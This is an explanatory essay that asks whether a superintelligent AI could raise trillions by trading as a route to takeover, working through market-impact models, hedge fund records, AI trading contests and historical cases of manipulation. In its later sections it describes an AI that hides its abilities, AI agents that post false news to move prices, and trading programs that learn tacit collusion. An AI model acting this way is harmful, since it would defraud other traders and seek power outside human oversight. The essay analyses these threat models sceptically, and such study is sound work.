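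| 2% | $10 billion | 100% | $67 million |

A trader with an edge of 0.5%, which is very good by human standards, makes about $1 million. Neither a larger account nor borrowing would increase that amount.

Doubling a trader's edge multiplies her profit by eight, because she earns twice as much on each dollar and can invest four times as many dollars. This is the best mathematical argument for the takeover scenario, since an AI that predicts prices only somewhat better than the best hedge fund could earn many times as much. Human traders' profits are therefore a poor guide to what a superintelligence could earn.

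But the last two rows are outside the range where the law has been reliably observed. The $2.5 billion order is a quarter of the day's volume, and the $10 billion order is all of it. If the trader with a 1% edge stopped at a tenth of the volume, she would make about $5.8 million instead of $8.3 million. With her order capped at a tenth of the volume, her profit would grow linearly with her edge instead of with its cube.

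The results also depend on *Y*. Halving it would quadruple both the best order size and the profit. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.842, but they measured volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices. For a price that moves randomly, this gap is about 1.6 times the standard deviation, so their figure would be nearer 1.3 if they had used the standard deviation for *σ*. Vasaikar found 0.69 for Apple, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. A value of 1 is therefore reasonable, though the true profit could easily be half as large or several times larger.

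The example leaves out the cost of selling, which is reasonable if the news becomes public and many people want to buy at the new price. If selling moves the price as much as buying did, the most profitable order falls to $156 million and the profit to about $260,000.

### What successful traders have earned

The best-known trading record belongs to the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, the firm of James Simons, whose income Tyler cited. Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), puts the fund's average annual return from 1988 to 2018 at about 66% before fees and 39% after. The fund made roughly $105 billion in trading profits over those years.

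That is a tiny fraction of what compounding would have produced. A fund that started with $20 million and grew by 60% a year for 31 years would have more than $40 trillion. Medallion never approached this size because Renaissance limited its growth. The firm returned outside investors' money until, by the mid-2000s, almost all the fund's investors were employees, and it has kept the fund to around $10 billion by paying out the profits. Renaissance also runs funds for outsiders that hold shares for longer and can take far more money, but their returns have been much more ordinary.

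A $10 billion fund that earns 66% a year makes $6.6 billion annually. If it stayed that size, it would need about 450 years to make $3 trillion. An AI could presumably beat Renaissance, but the people running Renaissance were better at trading than almost anyone else and had every reason to compound their wealth, and they decided that putting more money in the fund would not help them.

The same thing happens on a much smaller scale. On February 10, 2020, a little more than a week before the market crashed over COVID-19, one private investor who had previously held only index funds moved about a tenth of his portfolio into options that would pay off if American shares fell. The options lost about 40% at first, but at one point they were worth 30 to 50 times what he had paid. He sold them in stages for a total of about ten times what he had put in.

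He then traded almost full time for a couple of years. After six years his portfolio had grown about ninefold, by his own rough estimate. At 2% a day, that would have taken 111 trading days. He was investing only a private fortune, but as it grew he found it increasingly hard to buy or sell enough shares and options in smaller companies without affecting their prices, and he traded less. He says he can't rule out luck, and he has not published a record of his trades.

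### Who loses the money

A trader's profits from superior information come at the expense of other traders. In Kyle's model, the informed trader's expected profit equals the noise traders' expected loss. All investors can gain when companies do well, but if one investor earns more than the market, the others must together earn less. An AI that made $3 trillion by trading on superior information would leave other people $3 trillion poorer than they would otherwise have been.

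A loss of $3 trillion may be hard to notice. The world's listed shares are worth more than $100 trillion, so if the loss were spread evenly over their owners, each would lose less than 3% of the value of their shares. Share prices often move by more than that in a month, so most people would have no way to tell that anything was wrong.

Losses to a trader with superior information would fall mostly on people who trade often. Someone who buys shares and keeps them for 30 years loses almost nothing to better traders. Many frequent traders are professionals who measure their trading costs carefully. Market makers who kept losing money would offer worse prices or stop trading, and funds would look for another way to invest.

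In Kyle's model, noise traders keep trading however much they lose, but real ones can trade less. A pension fund, for example, could adjust its holdings once a year instead of every month. If losses to the informed trader led noise traders to cut their trading by half, her profit in the model would also fall by half.

Not everyone can leave the market, however, because retired people sell shares to pay their bills and companies that buy parts from abroad need foreign currency. Another reader of the dialogue expected that a superhuman trader would make money until people became afraid to trade except for the long term, and would then collect a large fee on every remaining trade. If $500 billion of shares changed hands each day, roughly the scale of American trading in the early 2020s, a fee of 0.1% would bring in $126 billion a year. But the volume would probably shrink, and any rival that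 charged less could take the business.

### Many edges at once

The limit on what an AI can earn from one trade does not by itself limit its total profit, because it could profit from many unrelated trades. A hedge fund can study only as many companies as its analysts have time for, but an AI with twice as much hardware could study twice as many. If it found a drug company whose trial was about to succeed, it could buy shares until they were no longer underpriced, then move on to a shipping company or a bank.

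This reply is correct but incomplete, because most companies are much smaller than the one in the example. In the square-root formula, the profit from a given edge is proportional to the share's daily trading volume. An edge of 0.5% earns $1.04 million in a share with $10 billion of daily volume, but only about $1,000 in a share with $10 million. The AI would need a thousand of these small edges to match the large one. Its total profit therefore depends on the combined volume of the markets in which it has an edge, not on the number of edges.

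If an AI had a new 0.5% edge every day in every share in a market with $500 billion of daily volume, it would make about $52 million a day, or $13 billion a year. That is twice what the Medallion fund earns at its average return.

An AI with perfect foresight would know every day's closing prices in advance. If each share's daily volatility is 2%, its price rises or falls by about 1.6% on an average day. If the AI traded up to a tenth of the volume in each share and could close its positions without moving the price, it would make about $600 million a day under the square-root law, or $150 billion a year. Earning $3 trillion would take about 20 years.

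An AI could raise this figure by trading in and out of the same share several times a day, and by also trading bonds, currencies and futures. Currencies and government bonds trade in very large amounts, although their prices usually move less than share prices. Including them might multiply the total several times, so perfect foresight in every market could perhaps earn a trillion dollars within a few years if nobody responded.

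No real system would have perfect foresight, though, and its edges would overlap. Dealers who see heavy buying of one bank's shares often raise the prices of other banks' shares too, and a wrong forecast of interest rates could ruin hundreds of trades that looked separate. Competitors may also find and use up the same edges, and the estimate does not account for that.

A superintelligence that traded alone in human markets could therefore plausibly make tens of billions of dollars a year, and possibly hundreds of billions. It would be richer than any hedge fund and could buy large companies. But it would still fall far short of $3.2 trillion in three years, particularly if it started with $1 million and had to earn its capital first.

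### Betting on the progress of AI

An advanced AI, or the company that built it, would know how capable the AI was when hardly anyone else did. If investors were underestimating AI, this knowledge might be worth more than many facts about drug trials, because the AI's capabilities could affect the price of almost everything.

Real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation, are an obvious thing to bet on. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use standard economic theory to argue that long-term real rates should rise if people expect AI either to greatly speed up growth or to threaten human extinction. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die soon. With fewer savings available to lend, borrowers have to pay higher rates.

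Chow, Halperin and Mazlish estimated the effect on interest rates in an earlier online essay. In their simplest model, the real interest rate would rise from 3% to 31% if economic growth were certain to rise from 2% to 30% a year. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. They concluded that either powerful AI was probably not close or investors had badly misjudged it, in which case someone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

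The usual way to make this bet is to short government bonds. A bond's payments are fixed, so it loses value when newer bonds pay more. Chow and colleagues considered a rise in interest rates of three percentage points. Privately held American government bonds lose about 4% of their value for each point, so they would lose about 12% in total. Those bonds were worth about $17 trillion, so their owners would lose about $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of this loss would come from bonds with over ten years to run, which gives the paper's estimate of $1 trillion at stake.

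This is the total loss to everyone who holds the longer bonds, and one trader could not collect all of it. Chow and colleagues also mention a fund that bets against long-term bonds with three times its investors' money and would return about 162% if rates rose by three percentage points. A trader with $10 billion in such a fund would make about $16 billion. To make $1 trillion, she would have to start with more than $600 billion. The bet would multiply her money by about 2.6 once, while the original claim was that it would multiply by 147 every year.

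The trader also may not know which way to bet. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looked at 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when major AI companies released new models. Yields on American government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and were still lower 15 trading days later. Someone who knew about the releases in advance and bet on higher rates would have lost money. If they had shorted a fund of long-term bonds that gains 20% when rates fall by one percentage point, a fall of 0.12 points would have lost them 2.4%.

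Fifteen dates is a small sample, and these releases were much less dramatic than the arrival of a superintelligence would be. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may have lowered their expectations of growth, or come to see both extinction and extreme abundance as less likely. The theory is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In his model, AI that automates most human labor can raise growth from 2% to 11% while the safest interest rate falls to near zero, so a trader could be right about AI and still lose money on bonds.

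An AI with a secret plan also has a timing problem. The bet pays only when other investors change their minds, so the AI needs them to find out how capable AI has become. If it hides its abilities to avoid a response, it delays its profit. Chow and colleagues point out that the market might never correct itself if a hostile AI took over suddenly, but an AI that could do that would not need the money.

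An AI company could make a narrower bet with a clearer direction. Before releasing a program that does bookkeeping, it could short the shares of companies that sell bookkeeping software. Suppose one of these companies is worth $20 billion and loses half its value. A trader who had shorted 5% of its shares would make at most $500 million, and less if her own selling had pushed the price down. She would need 2,000 trades like this to make $1 trillion.

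## How quickly markets absorb new trading strategies

An AI with perfect foresight could perhaps make $150 billion a year from trading shares if nobody responded. But other traders do respond to someone who keeps winning, so its actual earnings would depend on how long its advantage lasted.

A method for finding information can stay profitable longer than any one piece of information. A trader who knows that a new drug works can profit until the share price reflects this, which may take only hours. If she also has a reliable method for judging drug trials, she can profit again from the next drug, and keep doing so until other people find the method or refuse to trade with her.

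### How an edge wears away

A trader's buying pushes the price toward the true value and may also leave a pattern. If a share usually keeps rising for an hour after she starts to buy, a rival's program can learn to buy in the first few minutes without knowing anything about the company. Rivals probably learn this gradually, since the Tokyo study by Maitrier and colleagues suggests that other traders rarely recognize an informed buyer while she is trading.

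Rivals can also copy a trader's method. They can hire her employees, read the same research, or test the same data until they find the same pattern. Secrecy can delay this for a long time, as the Medallion fund's three-decade record shows. Nobody can hire an AI away from its owner, but someone might steal a copy or train a similar system.

People who lose money to a successful trader may also stop trading with her. On an exchange, they usually don't know who she is, but banks that deal in currencies and bonds often do, and can quote her a worse price or refuse to trade. Bookmakers do the same to gamblers who win too often. An AI could spread its trades over many accounts, but each extra account gives someone another chance to find out who controls them.

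### Why some profit always remains

Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, explained why competition doesn't remove all of the profit. Research costs money, while anyone can see prices for free. If prices already reflected everything that research could uncover, nobody could recover the cost of research, so people would stop doing it. Prices would then contain less information, and research would become profitable again. The market settles where the profit from being informed roughly covers the cost of becoming informed.

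In Kyle's model, if *n* traders all know an asset's true value and trade in a single round, each earns *NS*/(√*n*(*n* + 1)) on average, where *N* measures the amount of noise trading and *S* the uncertainty about the value. The results below are for *N* = 1 million shares and *S* = $2.

| Informed traders | Profit of each | Combined profit | Share of the price gap they close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 50% |
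| 2 | $471,000 | $943,000 | 67% |
| 5 | $149,000 | $745,000 | 83% |
| 10 | $57,500 | $575,000 | 91% |
| 100 | $1,980 | $198,000 | 99% |

A second trader hardly reduces the combined profit, but the first trader's own profit falls by more than half. If finding the true value costs $50,000 per round, eleven traders can trade profitably, each earning about $50,250 before that cost. A twelfth would reduce each trader's earnings to $44,400, and all of them would lose money. If the research costs only $5,000, 53 traders can trade profitably, and together they close 98% of the gap between the price and the true value.

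The profit that survives competition therefore mostly covers the cost of research. An AI that could do the same research for $5 would keep nearly all of its $50,250 per round, but it would still earn only a twentieth of what it could make if it alone knew the value.

Spreading orders over the day doubles a lone trader's profit in Kyle's model, but it stops helping when two traders know the same thing, because each wants to trade before the other. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that if trading is frequent enough, the price reflects almost all of their information immediately, and their combined profit shrinks toward zero. Traders rush less when each knows something different, as two separately built AIs probably would.

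### What happened to published strategies

Academic journals are useful for studying how traders copy strategies, because each article's publication date marks when its strategy became available to everyone. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 characteristics that 80 earlier studies had linked to later share returns. One was momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. For each characteristic, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the best prospects and shorting the fifth with the worst.

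These portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month during the years the original studies covered. Returns were 26% lower between the end of a study's data and its publication, a period that averaged about 56 months, and 58% lower after publication.

The first drop sets an upper limit on the effect of luck. Researchers who test enough patterns will find some that worked only by chance, and those patterns stop working in new data. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the articles. They also found that, after publication, trading volume rose in the relevant shares and short selling rose in the shares that the strategies bet against. Returns held up better in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, but those shares are of little use to anyone investing billions.

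Copying may explain less of the decline than this suggests. Unpublished strategies that a computer finds by searching data for patterns, without any theory, go on to earn about 51% of their original return, compared with 53% for published strategies. If the returns of unpublished strategies fall just as much, some of the decline must come from luck or from general improvements in the market.

Decay also seems to have sped up. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, from the investment firm CFM, measures the fall in each strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above the safe interest rate divided by the typical variation in that return. The fall is about five percentage points larger for each later year of publication, so a strategy published in 2000 would lose about 50 points more than one published in 1990. This may be partly because later articles relied more on patterns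 that arose by chance.

Still, the portfolios kept about 42% of their original return over an average of 13 years after publication, before trading costs.

 

Decay can be this slow because a weak pattern is hard to tell from luck. Suppose a strategy earns 0.58% in an average month, but its monthly return typically varies by 3 percentage points either way. A rival who sees the results would need about nine years of them before the average was two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The rival may therefore take that long to decide whether the strategy is worth copying.

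### Races that last microseconds

Price differences that any trader can recognize disappear much faster. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund called SPY both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so when one price jumps, the other has to follow. Budish, Cramton and Shim measured how long traders had to buy the cheaper one and sell the other. According to a Richmond Fed summary of their work, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to New York, so traders had little room to get faster.

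But the profit from each opportunity stayed about the same, because the size of the gap depends on how far the first price jumps, and faster computers don't change that. Competition determined who got the money and how much they spent on equipment to get it. Budish, Cramton and Shim estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured such races using every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. These messages show who lost a race as well as who won, because they include the exchange's replies to orders that arrived too late. Ordinary order-book records leave out those failed orders.

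Traders raced about 537 times a day over the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, or roughly once a minute. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometers. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly after a competitor's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers let it through first. The average race was worth about £2, and six firms won 82% of the races.

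Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, so these small prizes add up. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes totaled about $4.8 billion in the world's stock markets in 2018, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They assume that other countries' markets work like London's.

An AI with all of high-frequency trading to itself would make more than the billion or two a year that one commenter estimated in an online debate about AI takeover. Even the bottom of the range is above $2 billion, and it covers only speed races in shares. Fast traders also earn money by quoting prices to other people, and by trading bonds, currencies and futures. Jane Street, which trades in many of these markets, had net trading revenue of about $20.5 billion in 2024, although it holds many of its positions for much longer than a millisecond.

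The commenter's conclusion still holds after the correction. He defined a takeover as capturing a quarter of the world's output, or about $21 trillion a year at the time. Jane Street's revenue is about a thousandth of that.

Superhuman intelligence would also be of limited use at such speeds, and even the most intelligent trader needs equipment next to the exchange. An AI might design faster chips, but if it won every race to trade first, slower firms would offer worse prices to protect themselves. Exchanges could also end the races by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and matching them all at one price.

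### How fast prices take in the news

Some public information takes longer to understand, such as the long and complicated minutes that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes of its interest-rate meetings. Abbas, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*, looked at how American share prices moved after these releases. Since 2017, the direction of the move in the first 15 seconds has more consistently matched the direction after 15 minutes. Before then, the two seemed unrelated. Nobody can read the minutes in 15 seconds, so programs are presumably reading them.

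The evidence that language models caused this is weak. The full analysis, by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares only 15 releases before 2017 with 15 after, and leaves out releases that moved the index by 0.2% or less. It uses 2017 as the dividing line because a paper that year introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. ChatGPT appeared five years later, so older text-reading programs or faster trading could explain much of the change.

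Either way, an AI would gain little by reading the minutes faster than everyone else, because it would have only a few seconds to use what it learned. To gain more, it would have to notice something that other traders still hadn't understood after 15 minutes.

In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) tested language models on headlines about individual companies. They asked ChatGPT whether each headline was good, bad or unclear news for the share price, then calculated what a trader would have earned by buying after good news and shorting after bad. They used headlines from after the model's training data ended, so that the data could not include the price moves that followed.

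Portfolios based on GPT-4's answers matched the market's initial reaction on about 90% of days. Nobody could have traded on that reaction, since prices had already moved. But the answers also predicted some of the later price movements, mainly in small companies and after bad news.

The returns fell as more people adopted language models. This is consistent with many traders asking similar programs about the same headlines, although other changes in the market could have contributed. The strategy could only be used with small sums anyway, because shares in small companies trade in small amounts and are often expensive to short.

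### Language models with trading accounts

Tests on past data can overstate a model's trading skill if its training data covers the same period, so live trading is a fairer test. In autumn 2025, the laboratory nof1 ran a contest, Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrencies with $10,000. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, the winner finished with $12,231 and the worst with $4,126. Together, the six lost about 30% of their money.

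Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, ran a longer test at the University of Hong Kong's business school. Ten models began trading in April 2026 with $100,000 each, mainly in currencies, and chose their own strategies. After six weeks, the results ranged from a gain of 9.9% to a loss of 15.1%. Four families of models have reported results in both tests:

| Model family | Alpha Arena, 2025 | Hong Kong test, 2026 |
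|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +22% | +9.9% |
| DeepSeek | +5% | −15.1% |
| Claude | −42% | Substantial loss |
| GPT | −59% | Near zero |

Qwen's two wins are limited evidence of skill, because the winner of the first contest would have had a 10% chance of winning the second by luck alone. DeepSeek fell from second place to last. The two contests also used different versions of the models and different markets.

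Luck could easily account for the range of results in Hong Kong. The best and worst of ten unskilled traders will typically be about three standard deviations apart, so a range of 25 percentage points implies a standard deviation of about 8 points. Major currencies typically move about 2.7% in six weeks, so the results of a trader who borrows enough to triple her exposure would vary by about 8%.

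A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good by professional standards, needs about four years before her record is two standard errors above zero. To reach that threshold in six weeks, she would need a ratio of about 6. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* warns that its results do not definitively measure long-term investment ability. *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* reports that Alpha Arena's organizers gave a similar warning about randomness.

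These tests can rule out a very large and steady advantage, such as 2% a day, but not a modest one. They also show that general ability doesn't translate directly into trading profits. HKU Business School found that the best models on reasoning and programming tests were not necessarily the best traders. LiveTradeBench (2025), a 50-day test of 21 language models by Yu, Li and You, likewise found that models people preferred in conversation did not reliably trade better.

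Funds that use AI to choose investments have longer records, though most rely on older and narrower systems. The IMF cites research by Chen and Ren (2022), who found that AI-powered mutual funds did not beat the market but beat comparable funds run by people. The AI-powered funds chose better shares and traded less often. By contrast, AI-run exchange-traded funds, whose shares investors can buy like those of a company, replace their holdings about once a month, while a typical fund with human managers takes much more than a year. These exchange-traded funds held less than $1 billion in total in 2024, so investors had not yet shown much confidence in them.

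The evidence from forecasting contests is more favorable to AI. An AI won the 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which entrants give probabilities for future events. Such forecasts could help a trader judge an election or a regulator's decision. But a trader has to be more accurate than the market price, not just more accurate than other entrants in a contest, and then has to find someone willing to take the other side of the trade.

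### If a rival AI is a few months behind

Past strategies decayed because people of similar ability could find the same patterns. A superintelligence with no equal would not have this problem. Human firms might see its profits and even obtain a list of its trades without knowing how it chose them. Its purchases would still move prices, and people who kept losing would withdraw, but its method could remain valuable for years.

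The first superintelligence would soon have a competitor if the strongest AI companies stay only months apart. The ten models in the Hong Kong test came from ten different developers. The owner would also have to keep the system private, because selling access would give every customer the same trading advantage.

If the first superintelligence had the market to itself for six months, it could make about $75 billion with perfect foresight about share prices. With a more realistic edge of 0.5% in every share, it would make about $6.5 billion. Both figures assume it already has enough capital on the first day.

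Even a weaker rival could reduce the leader's profit. Suppose the rival's trading brings prices close enough to their true values to remove 90% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that the leader could exploit. The leader's typical edge would then fall to about 32% of its former size, and so would its profit in Kyle's model. Under the square-root law, profit is proportional to the cube of the edge, so only about 3% of it would remain.

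Profit would fall less for an AI whose edge was so large that trading volume had limited how much it could trade. In a share with $10 billion of daily volume, an AI with a 2% edge makes about $15.8 million if it never trades more than a tenth of the volume. If a rival cuts the edge to 0.63%, the AI makes $2.1 million, or 13% as much. A small lead in ability could therefore still be worth a lot of money, but much less than a monopoly on superhuman trading.

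The leader could also keep finding new strategies. If each one earned $10 million a month at first and lost half its profit every six months, an AI that found ten a month would eventually earn about $870 million a month in total. If rivals copied its strategies fast enough to halve each one's profit every month instead, it would earn about $140 million a month. It could make up the difference by finding strategies six times as fast, as long as the market had enough undiscovered ones.

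All of this assumes that the AIs compete. Trading programs can also learn to keep their profits high by not competing too hard. A second AI would then reduce the first one's profits by much less.

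## Moving prices on purpose: manipulation and collusion

A trader can also make money by changing a price instead of predicting it. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale (1992), in *Stock-Price Manipulation*, distinguish three ways to do this: taking an action that changes what an asset is worth, spreading false information about it, and buying and selling it in ways that mislead other traders. If any of these worked on a large enough scale, an AI could escape some of the limits on honest trading, because it would not have to wait for prices to be wrong.

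### Actions that change the value

In 1901, according to Allen and Gale, managers of the American Steel and Wire Company shorted their own company's shares and then closed its mills. The share price fell from about $60 to about $40. The managers bought shares to close their bets and reopened the mills, and the price recovered. They made about $20 a share at the expense of people who bought from them near $60 or sold to them near $40.

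Closing a mill costs the company money, but its shareholders bear most of that cost, so the scheme can be profitable even when the closure is wasteful. But the scheme requires control over the company, and American law has forbidden company officers to short their own company's shares since 1934.

An outsider has to do damage some other way. In April 2017, a man bombed the team bus of the German football club Borussia Dortmund after buying options that would pay off if the club's shares fell. He reportedly made only a few thousand euros, and the unusual purchase helped the police find him. Musk's imagined AI would do the same on a much larger scale, buying defense shares and then starting a war. In both cases, the profit depends on the size of the bet rather than the amount of damage, and a large bet made just before a disaster attracts attention.

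### False news

On April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The S&P 500 fell about 0.9% within roughly two minutes, erasing $136 billion in market value. It recovered nearly all of the loss within about six minutes of the tweet.

No one could have taken the $136 billion. A trader who had shorted $1 billion of the index beforehand, and somehow bought it all back at the lowest price, would have made about $9 million. Only people who sold during those six minutes lost money, including the owners of programs that traded on headlines automatically.

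A false headline on April 7, 2025 had a larger effect. It claimed that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs on every country except China. The S&P 500 had been down 4.7% earlier that morning and had recovered part of that loss before the headline appeared. It then jumped in less than ten minutes to a peak gain of 3.4%. The White House called the report fake, and the index had fallen back within about half an hour of the first posts.

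This headline seems to have begun as a misreading of a television interview, not as a plan to make money. Traders also had good reason to take it seriously. Trump announced a 90-day pause two days later, and the index rose 9.5% that day.

False news can be profitable because it costs almost nothing to produce and moves prices as much as equally believable true news. But the most valuable lies tend to be ones that someone important will quickly contradict. The White House can deny a false report about itself in minutes. A rumor about a small company's drug trial might last for days, but few people trade small companies' shares, which limits the profit.

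An AI could make its lies more convincing by supporting them with many false sources, and could adjust them as people responded. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, built a simulated market in which a trading agent learns by trial and error and can use a language model to post to a social media feed that other traders read. This kind of agent can learn from the results which posts move a price, which a human manipulator has to guess.

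The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) expects a lasting imbalance between AI agents and people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, he argues that the agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents, which could make prices harder to read. But traders can protect themselves from an AI's lies without understanding it, by waiting for confirmation before they trade. Each false report that fools them gives them more reason to wait.

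### Trading alone

Pushing a price up and then selling is less obviously profitable. In the small order book at the start, a buyer who immediately resold her 100 shares lost $23. Allen and Gale showed that a manipulator can still profit if other investors mistake her for someone with inside knowledge.

Suppose a share is worth $60 if a large buyer knows something good about the company and $50 if she doesn't. If investors think that 90% of large buyers know something, they will pay $59 after seeing a large purchase. A manipulator who knows nothing and bought at an average of $54 can sell at $59 before anyone finds out. The people who buy from her lose $9 a share. They would have gained $1 a share if she had been informed, and they think that is nine times as likely, so $59 is a reasonable price for them to pay.

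This works only while manipulators are rare. If half of large buyers know nothing, investors will pay only $55, and the manipulator's profit falls from $5 a share to $1. An AI that kept doing this would teach other traders to ignore large purchases.

The square-root law seems to offer another way to profit from moving prices. Under this law, if an order for one unit moves the price by $1, an order for four units moves it by only $2. If a trader could raise the price by $4 with four separate purchases, then sell everything in one order that lowered it by $2, she could profit from the trades alone. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Gur Huberman and Werner Stanzl, 2004) showed that such schemes are possible unless lasting price impact is proportional to the size of an order.

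But the law applies to the whole series of purchases, so buying four units in a row raises the price by $2, not $4. The trader pays an average of $1.33 above the starting price. She then sells at an average of only $0.67 above it, losing $0.67 on each unit. Pushing a price therefore usually loses money. It is profitable when other people then trade in the same direction, or when the manipulator has a larger bet elsewhere that depends on the price.

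### Jane Street in India

In an interim order in July 2025, the Indian securities regulator accused Jane Street of using a larger bet of this kind. It alleged that the firm had moved the prices of shares in Indian stock indexes to profit from options on those indexes. The regulator calculated that on January 17, 2024, Jane Street lost about $7 million on shares and futures but made about $88 million on options.

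By the regulator's measure, trading in options on the bank index that day was more than 300 times as large as trading in the banks' shares. A fairly small push to the share prices could therefore change the value of a very large bet. The losers would have been the people on the other side of the options, many of them individuals. An earlier study by the regulator found that 93% of individual traders in such contracts lost money over three years.

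The regulator ordered Jane Street to hand over about $567 million in alleged unlawful gains and temporarily banned it from the Indian market. The alleged conduct began in January 2023, about two and a half years before the order, and the stock exchange had warned the firm in February 2025. Regulators can therefore take a long time to act, even when they know who is trading.

Jane Street denied the allegations and said it had been doing ordinary index arbitrage, which means trading on gaps between the price of an index's shares and the price implied by its options. Such arbitrage also involves buying in one market and selling in another, so the trading pattern alone does not show whether the firm intended to manipulate prices. The firm deposited the money, and the regulator lifted the ban later that month. In September 2025, Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal for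 documents it said it needed for its defense, and the tribunal paused the regulator's hearings while it considered the request. The interim order was not a final finding of guilt.

Even if every allegation is correct, $567 million over more than two years is less than 3% of the firm's net trading revenue for 2024 alone.

### How the Hunt brothers lost the silver market

A trader corners a market by buying so much of an asset that other people have to buy it from her. Many traders in silver futures have promised to deliver silver later without owning any. If one person holds most of the available silver, those traders have to pay her price or break their promises.

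Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, brothers from a Texas oil family, began buying silver in the early 1970s and bought much more in 1979. With their partners, they controlled well over 100 million ounces through physical silver and futures contracts. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to almost $50 in January 1980. At that price, 100 million ounces was worth about $5 billion on paper.

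High prices encouraged people to melt down coins and silverware, which increased the supply. In early January, the New York exchange where much of the silver traded limited how many futures contracts one trader could hold. Two weeks later, it allowed only trades that closed existing positions, so nobody could open a new bet that the price would rise. The Hunts complained that some members of the exchange's board had bet that the price would fall.

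By late March, silver had fallen below $11 and the brothers could not pay what they owed. A group of banks lent the family's companies $1.1 billion to prevent the losses from spreading. In 1988, a jury found that the brothers had conspired to corner the market, and they filed for bankruptcy.

The Hunts had physical silver, great wealth and years of preparation, but the exchange could defeat them without taking any of their silver, by changing what they and other traders could do with futures contracts. An AI might avoid the Hunts' heavy borrowing, but it could not stop an exchange from changing its rules unless it had some power over the exchange.

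### When competing traders hold back

Informed traders who compete in Kyle's model lose much of their profit, but they could keep it by trading less and acting like a single trader. The results below use the same market as before, in which a lone informed trader makes $1 million per round.

| Informed traders | Profit of each when they compete | Profit of each as a cartel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
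| 2 | $471,000 | $500,000 | 6% |
| 5 | $149,000 | $200,000 | 34% |
| 10 | $57,500 | $100,000 | 74% |
| 100 | $1,980 | $10,000 | 405% |

Each member of the cartel can make more in a single round by cheating. With two traders, one who secretly buys more makes $562,500 on average that round, while the other makes only $375,000. If the other then competes normally, the cheater makes about $29,000 less in each later round than in the cartel, so cheating pays unless the punishment lasts at least three rounds. A larger cartel has more to gain from colluding but is harder to hold together, because the temptation to cheat is greater. With ten traders, a cheater triples her profit for one round.

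The traders also have to notice the cheating. In the two-trader case, the cheater's extra buying raises the price by about 25 cents, while random orders from noise traders typically move it by $1. In this simple model, cheating would be just as hard to see with less noise, because the informed traders would trade correspondingly less to avoid revealing what they know.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) changes Kyle's model in ways that make cheating easier to detect. It adds investors who pay little attention to news and buy more when the price is low. Its market maker cares about the cost of holding shares as well as setting an accurate price. A new asset arrives each round, and two or more informed traders know its value exactly.

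They then replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of how good every possible order is in every situation. It knows the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After each round, it updates one entry:

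new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *ρ* × best estimate for the next situation)

Here *α* is how quickly the program replaces old experience with new, and *ρ* is how much it values future profit. At first the program often chooses orders at random, but over time it increasingly chooses the order with the highest estimate.

The programs cannot send messages and have no information that they have rivals, yet they learned to earn more than traders would if they competed. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two separate reasons for this.

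When there is little noise and many investors ignore the news, the programs learn to punish aggressive trading. They usually trade cautiously, so the price moves only moderately. If the price moves too far, which suggests that somebody has traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while and earn less. The programs learn this without reasoning about each other, by finding that trading cautiously is more profitable after a moderate price move and trading aggressively is more profitable after a large one.

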